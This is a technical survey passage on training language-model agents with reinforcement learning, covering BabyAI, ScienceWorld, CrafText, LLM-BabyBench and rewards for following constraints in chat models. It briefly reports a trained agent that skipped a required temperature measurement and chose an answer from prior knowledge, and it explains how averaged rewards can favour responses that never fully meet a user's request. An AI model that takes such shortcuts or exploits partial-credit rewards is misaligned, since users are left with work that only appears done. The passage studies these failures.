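Xiong and colleagues, who developed PriorZero, argue that training a language model directly on reward scales poorly, because a single reward at the end of a long attempt makes the updates noisy. An agent they trained this way made little progress in Detective, a text adventure game. But direct training has worked well in BabyAI, at least when the agent has written observations and convenient commands.

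### AgentGym-RL

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5 without demonstrations in five kinds of environment, including BabyAI. At each turn the agent reads a description of what is in view, such as a closed yellow door two steps ahead and one step to the right, and writes its reasoning and a command. It has at most 20 turns and receives its reward at the end.

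The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt each mission eight times and compares the results. The update for attempt $i$ depends on how its reward differs from the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

If two of the eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the text the agent wrote in successful attempts more probable and the text it wrote in failures less probable. If all eight fail, every reward's difference from the average is zero and the agent learns nothing.

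Pretraining makes such complete failures less common. Before any further training, the 7-billion-parameter model completed two thirds of the BabyAI test missions. It did worst on the SynthLoc missions, whose instructions include location phrases, completing one in five. With a 20% chance of success on each attempt, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 83% of the time.

The table shows success rates on the BabyAI tests.

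| Model | Without BabyAI training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 52.22% | 93.33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 66.67% | 92.22% |
| The same, with attempts gradually lengthened | 66.67% | 96.67% |
| GPT-4o | 86.67% | – |
| OpenAI o3 | 94.44% | – |

These percentages fit a test of 90 missions, 55 of them in the "go to" group. If so, the best trained model completed 87 missions and o3 completed 85, so the two are effectively tied. The improvement from training is much larger, at 27 missions. A small model therefore reached the level of o3, although o3 had no practice in this environment.

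The best result came from a curriculum that limits the number of turns at first and raises the limit as training continues. In a web-search task, Xi and colleagues had found that agents allowed ten turns improved quickly before their performance collapsed, while agents allowed five improved steadily but soon stopped getting better. Raising the limit gradually avoided both problems. In BabyAI, this curriculum added four successes, all in the three groups where the model trained without it had done worst.

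The choice of algorithm also mattered. With REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient method, the 3-billion-parameter model reached only 70% in BabyAI, and even the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 84.44%.

### What the agent learned from reward

One of Xi and colleagues' examples shows what training can add when the agent already knows the words. The instruction was to go to a blue box, which was out of view. The untrained model went through a yellow door, a green one, a grey one and a red one, and found an empty room. It then went back and forth between rooms it had already explored until its turns ran out. The trained model followed the same route as far as the red door, but turned back without opening it. It returned to the start, tried a different green door and reached the box with its fourteenth command. The untrained model's written reasoning shows that it knew it was looking for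 a blue box, but it had no good way of searching for one.

Knowledge from text can also lead an agent to skip a step in its instructions. Xi and colleagues trained the agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, where one task was to measure the melting point of water. If the result was above −10°C, the agent had to select a red box, and otherwise a green one. The trained agent picked up the thermometer, but its command to select the water failed twice. It then selected the red box based on the fact that water melts at 0°C. This was the right box, but the agent scored zero because it had skipped the measurement. An agent that began with random weights would not have had this shortcut.

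Training with this method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.5 to 57 in ScienceWorld, but only from 9.76 to 26 in WebArena, a set of realistic simulated websites. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to ScienceWorld's clearer rules and feedback.

### Why these scores don't compare with the 2018 results

The 96.67% score is hard to compare with BabyAI's early results because the two agents faced different problems. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' 2018 agent received integer codes for the tiles in view and had to choose every turn and step itself. AgentGym-RL gives its agent a list of the visible objects with their distances and accepts commands such as "go to red ball 1", which a program carries out by finding the path and moving the agent along it. The 2018 agent needed over 100,000 demonstrations to learn to find and follow such paths in a single room.

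The prompt also includes the rule that a locked door needs a key of the same colour. In the original game, the agent has to work this out, which was one of the hardest parts of the task when the instruction didn't mention a locked door.

The language is also easier to handle, because the words "red ball" appear in the instruction, the description and the command. An agent can succeed by copying them, even if it knows nothing about colours. An agent that relied on copying would do just as well if "red" were replaced with "blick" in all three places. High scores in this version of BabyAI are therefore better evidence of sensible searching than of grounding.

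Sample efficiency is hard to compare as well. The 2018 measure counts every lesson an agent needs when it starts with no training. A pretrained model may need few lessons in BabyAI, but only because it has already learned from far more text than a person could read. This helps anyone who wants a useful agent, since the pretrained model already exists, but the small number of lessons is little evidence of how quickly a network can learn language from reward.

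A fairer test would give a network without a language model the same descriptions and commands. PriorZero provides something close to this.

### Combining a language model with search

PriorZero uses a language model to suggest actions and a separate network, called a world model, to predict their results. The world model starts untrained and learns from the agent's experience. The agent chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of actions with the world model and spends more time on the promising ones.

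The language model affects only the first step of each search. There, the agent mixes its suggestions with those of the world model:

$$P(a)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{world}}(a)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{language}}(a)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 during training. Xiong and colleagues describe a text adventure in which the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out again. The world model still favoured north, but the language model gave most of its probability to west, towards a hallway. If, for example, the world model gives north 0.7 and west 0.1, and the language model gives north 0.05 and west 0.8, the mixture gives north about 0.38 and west 0.45, so the search explores west first. Later steps of the search exist only as predicted vectors, which the language model can't take as input, so the agent uses the world model alone for those steps.

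PriorZero also trains the language model, but avoids waiting for the end of an attempt. The world model estimates the value $v$ of each situation, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there. After $n$ steps, the agent can judge an action by

$$A = r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n v(z_{t+n})-v(z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the world model's representation of the situation at step $t$. If the agent's position has improved more than expected, $A$ is positive and the language model becomes more likely to suggest that action. The estimates are useless at first, so the world model trains alone before the language model's first update. When Xiong and colleagues skipped this stage in the long adventure game Zork, performance collapsed. A version with a fixed language model helped early on but stopped improving later.

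In BabyAI, PriorZero's average return over 18 levels was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for UniZero, a similar agent without the language model's suggestions. Both used written descriptions and high-level commands, so most of PriorZero's performance didn't depend on those suggestions. The main exception was SynthLoc, which only PriorZero learned. That level alone would raise the average by 0.05, which is more than the difference between the agents' averages. If these scores come from the same stage of training, UniZero must have averaged slightly higher on the other 17 levels.

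### Plans in words, actions by reward

In a hierarchical agent, a language model breaks the instruction into simpler steps, and a separate policy learns to carry them out. This division suits environments without ready-made commands, because the policy can learn the low-level actions by trial and error.

Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues built such an agent, IGOR, in *Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments* (2024). A fine-tuned language model translated instructions into subtasks. A program called the task manager passed these to the policy one at a time, checked whether each was complete, and gave a reward of 1 when it was. People therefore had to define the subtasks in advance and write a verifier for each one.

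Its successor, SuperIgor, drops these intermediate checks. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in CrafText, an open-ended world with written instructions such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood". Training repeats four stages:

1. A 14-billion-parameter language model writes several plans for each instruction.
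2. A policy trains to carry out the plans, seeing one step at a time. It has to decide for itself when a step is finished, and receives a reward only for completing the whole instruction.
3. The policy tries each plan repeatedly, to measure how often the plan leads to success.
4. The language model trains on pairs of plans, so that it gives the more successful one a higher probability.

The single reward at the end would normally be too rare to learn from, so SuperIgor starts with plans that contain only one skill. Once the policy performs a skill reliably, training moves on to plans that combine mastered skills with at most one new skill. With human-written plans, an agent trained this way mastered 14 skills in ten billion steps, compared with five for an agent that trained on all the plans from the start. With plans from the language model, it mastered 12.

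CrafText can also show whether an agent uses its instruction. Many goals share the same early steps, such as collecting wood, so an agent could earn rewards by attempting many tasks regardless of the instruction. Volovikova and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent achieved the requested goals and triggered no extra achievements. On training instructions with several goals, SuperIgor succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 8% for agents that received only the instruction and 43% for an agent with human-written plans. SuperIgor's success rate was nearly the same on reworded instructions, at 20%.

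On new combinations of goals, SuperIgor succeeded 12% to 17% of the time, compared with about 22% for the agent with human-written plans. Volovikova and colleagues still conclude that SuperIgor generalises better, because its success rate fell less.

These success rates are low for a policy trained for five billion steps. A language model can supply the fact that a furnace requires stone, but the policy still has to learn from reward how to find stone and mine it. The plans also have to suit the policy. When the researchers kept the planner fixed and trained the policy for three times as long, the policy stopped improving. Letting the planner learn from the policy's results raised success rates on both familiar and new combinations.

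Other agents in richer worlds, such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), learn mainly from demonstrations. SIMA 2 is a general-purpose agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds and builds on the company's Gemini model. Volovikova and colleagues cite it for the point that collecting enough good demonstrations is expensive, which is one reason to learn from reward instead.

### Planning without trying anything

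The agents described so far could try an action, see the result and adjust their plan. The 2026 version of LLM-BabyBench removes this feedback to test how well language models can plan. Malek and colleagues give the model a description of the entire grid, including the coordinates of every object and the effects of every action. The model has to answer in a single response, without any training in BabyAI.

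In the first of three tests, the model receives a list of actions and has to work out where the agent will end up. In the second, it has to write a list of actions that takes the agent to a red ball, with other objects in the way. The table shows how the results depend on the number of actions. The last column gives the plan length at which half of a model's plans fail.

| Model | Correct final state, 26 or more actions | Working plan, 21–30 actions | Working plan, over 30 actions | Half of plans fail at |
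|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 59.6% | 36.4% | about 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 48.1% | 22.2% | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 45.4% | 13.1% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 8.2% | 6.1% | about 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 0% | 2.0% | under 7 |

The strongest models could follow a long plan much more reliably than they could write one. Kimi-K2.5 correctly predicted the result of 26 or more actions 93% of the time, which suggests that losing track of the agent's position wasn't what made the models fail at planning. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests used different levels. Predicting the final state is also easier in one way, since the layout doesn't matter unless something blocks the agent.

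In their responses, the two Claude models proposed an L-shaped route and checked the list of objects for anything in the way. If they found an obstacle, they moved the route over by a row or column and checked again. When this method finds a path, the path is efficient, which would explain why successful plans stayed close to the shortest possible length even on large grids. The method fails when the agent must first move away from the ball to get around an obstacle. Breadth-first search would solve every one of these problems, which is a good reason to have a language model translate the goal and leave the search to a planner.

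In the third test, the model turns a mission into a list of subgoals, such as picking up an object or opening a door. An improved version of BabyAI's bot then tries to carry out the list. The bot completed 76% to 89% of the missions, depending on the model, when it could add missing steps, but 36% to 72% when it had to follow the list exactly. For missions that needed ten or more subgoals, no model wrote a list that worked without added steps.

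Most of the incomplete lists left out doors that the agent had to open or objects that it had to move. For instance, one instruction mentioned a red door and a blue door. GPT-5.4's list included opening the red one but left out the other doors along the route, which the instruction didn't mention and the model had to find in the layout. In single-room levels, which have no doors, nearly all the models did equally well with and without the bot's help.

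The higher set of percentages is a generous measure of understanding. A model gets credit for understanding "go to the blue key" just by rewriting it as a subgoal for the blue key, and the bot does the rest. The lower set is a little harsh. The bot normally puts an object down once the agent no longer needs it, so a list without this step can count as incomplete even if the instruction never asked the agent to put anything down.

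Malek and colleagues left each model's reasoning setting at its default, so the scores don't show the models' best performance. The defaults also differed. Kimi-K2.5 reasoned for about four to six minutes per question and could write up to 16,384 tokens, twice the limit for the others. Even so, 28 of its 240 responses for the largest grids never arrived and counted as failures. More reasoning time might allow longer plans, and developers have since released stronger models.

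A language model also doesn't normally have to plan 30 actions without seeing their effects. BALROG (Paglieri and colleagues, 2025), a collection of games for testing language models, includes a version of BabyAI closer to the original. The model reads a description of what the agent can see and chooses one action at a time. It has to explore, which LLM-BabyBench doesn't require, but it can also notice that a route is blocked and try another. Results on one test therefore don't predict results on the other.

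### Rewarding text that meets stated constraints

The same training scheme works for chat models, whose only actions are the tokens they write. The state is the text so far, and a trajectory is a complete response. If a user asks for an answer in JSON format, a program can check whether the response is valid JSON and give a reward if it is, as BabyAI's verifier does when it checks whether the door is open.

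Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained chat models on requests with up to five constraints. They call a constraint hard if a program can check it, such as a required format or a number of words in capitals. Soft constraints, such as writing in a particular style, need a learned reward model. The reward for a response is the average over its $k$ constraints:

$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

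For a hard constraint, $r_i$ is 1 or 0. For a soft one, it is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response meets the constraint.

Averaging rewards across constraints makes them less sparse. If a model meets each of five constraints half the time, independently, it meets all five about once in 32 attempts. Averaging gives it some credit for a partly correct response. Ren and colleagues also included easier versions of each request, with only the first constraint, then the first two, and so on. Without these versions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.0 points lower on IFEval, a test of following constraints.

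The reward model learned from examples that the chat model produced. Suppose one request is to describe a kettle, and a second is to describe it in a cheerful tone. The response to the second request is labeled as an example of a cheerful tone, and the response to the first as a failure to use one. Some of these labels will be wrong, since a description can be cheerful without anyone asking, but they closely matched human judgments when checked.

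Training raised the IFEval score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 73.8 to 83.0 and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 43.6 to 65.2. The gains were usually smaller on tests with types of constraints not in the training data. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained 5.0 points on IFEval but only 0.4 on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations.

Unlike BabyAI's verifier, this kind of reward can favour responses that are never fully correct, because it is an average. Suppose one policy always meets four of the five constraints, for an average reward of 0.8. Another meets all five in 60% of its attempts and two in the rest, for an average of 0.76. Training favours the first policy, although it never satisfies a user who needs all five.

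The formula also has no term for how well the response answers the original request. A description of a kettle could be valid JSON with the right number of capital letters and still be useless to someone choosing a kettle. Ren and colleagues added over 6,000 mathematics and science questions to the training data, with a reward for correct answers, to protect the models' other abilities. Some scores on general tests still fell. One model improved by 7.4 points on IFEval, but its score on a writing test dropped from 7.6 to 7.1.

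Replacing the programs with a learned judge doesn't solve these problems and adds the judge's own errors, as with the vision-language models that judge robots. When Ren and colleagues used the reward model for hard constraints too, scores fell on all five tests they reported, including by 4.2 points on IFEval and 6.9 on Collie, another test of constrained writing.
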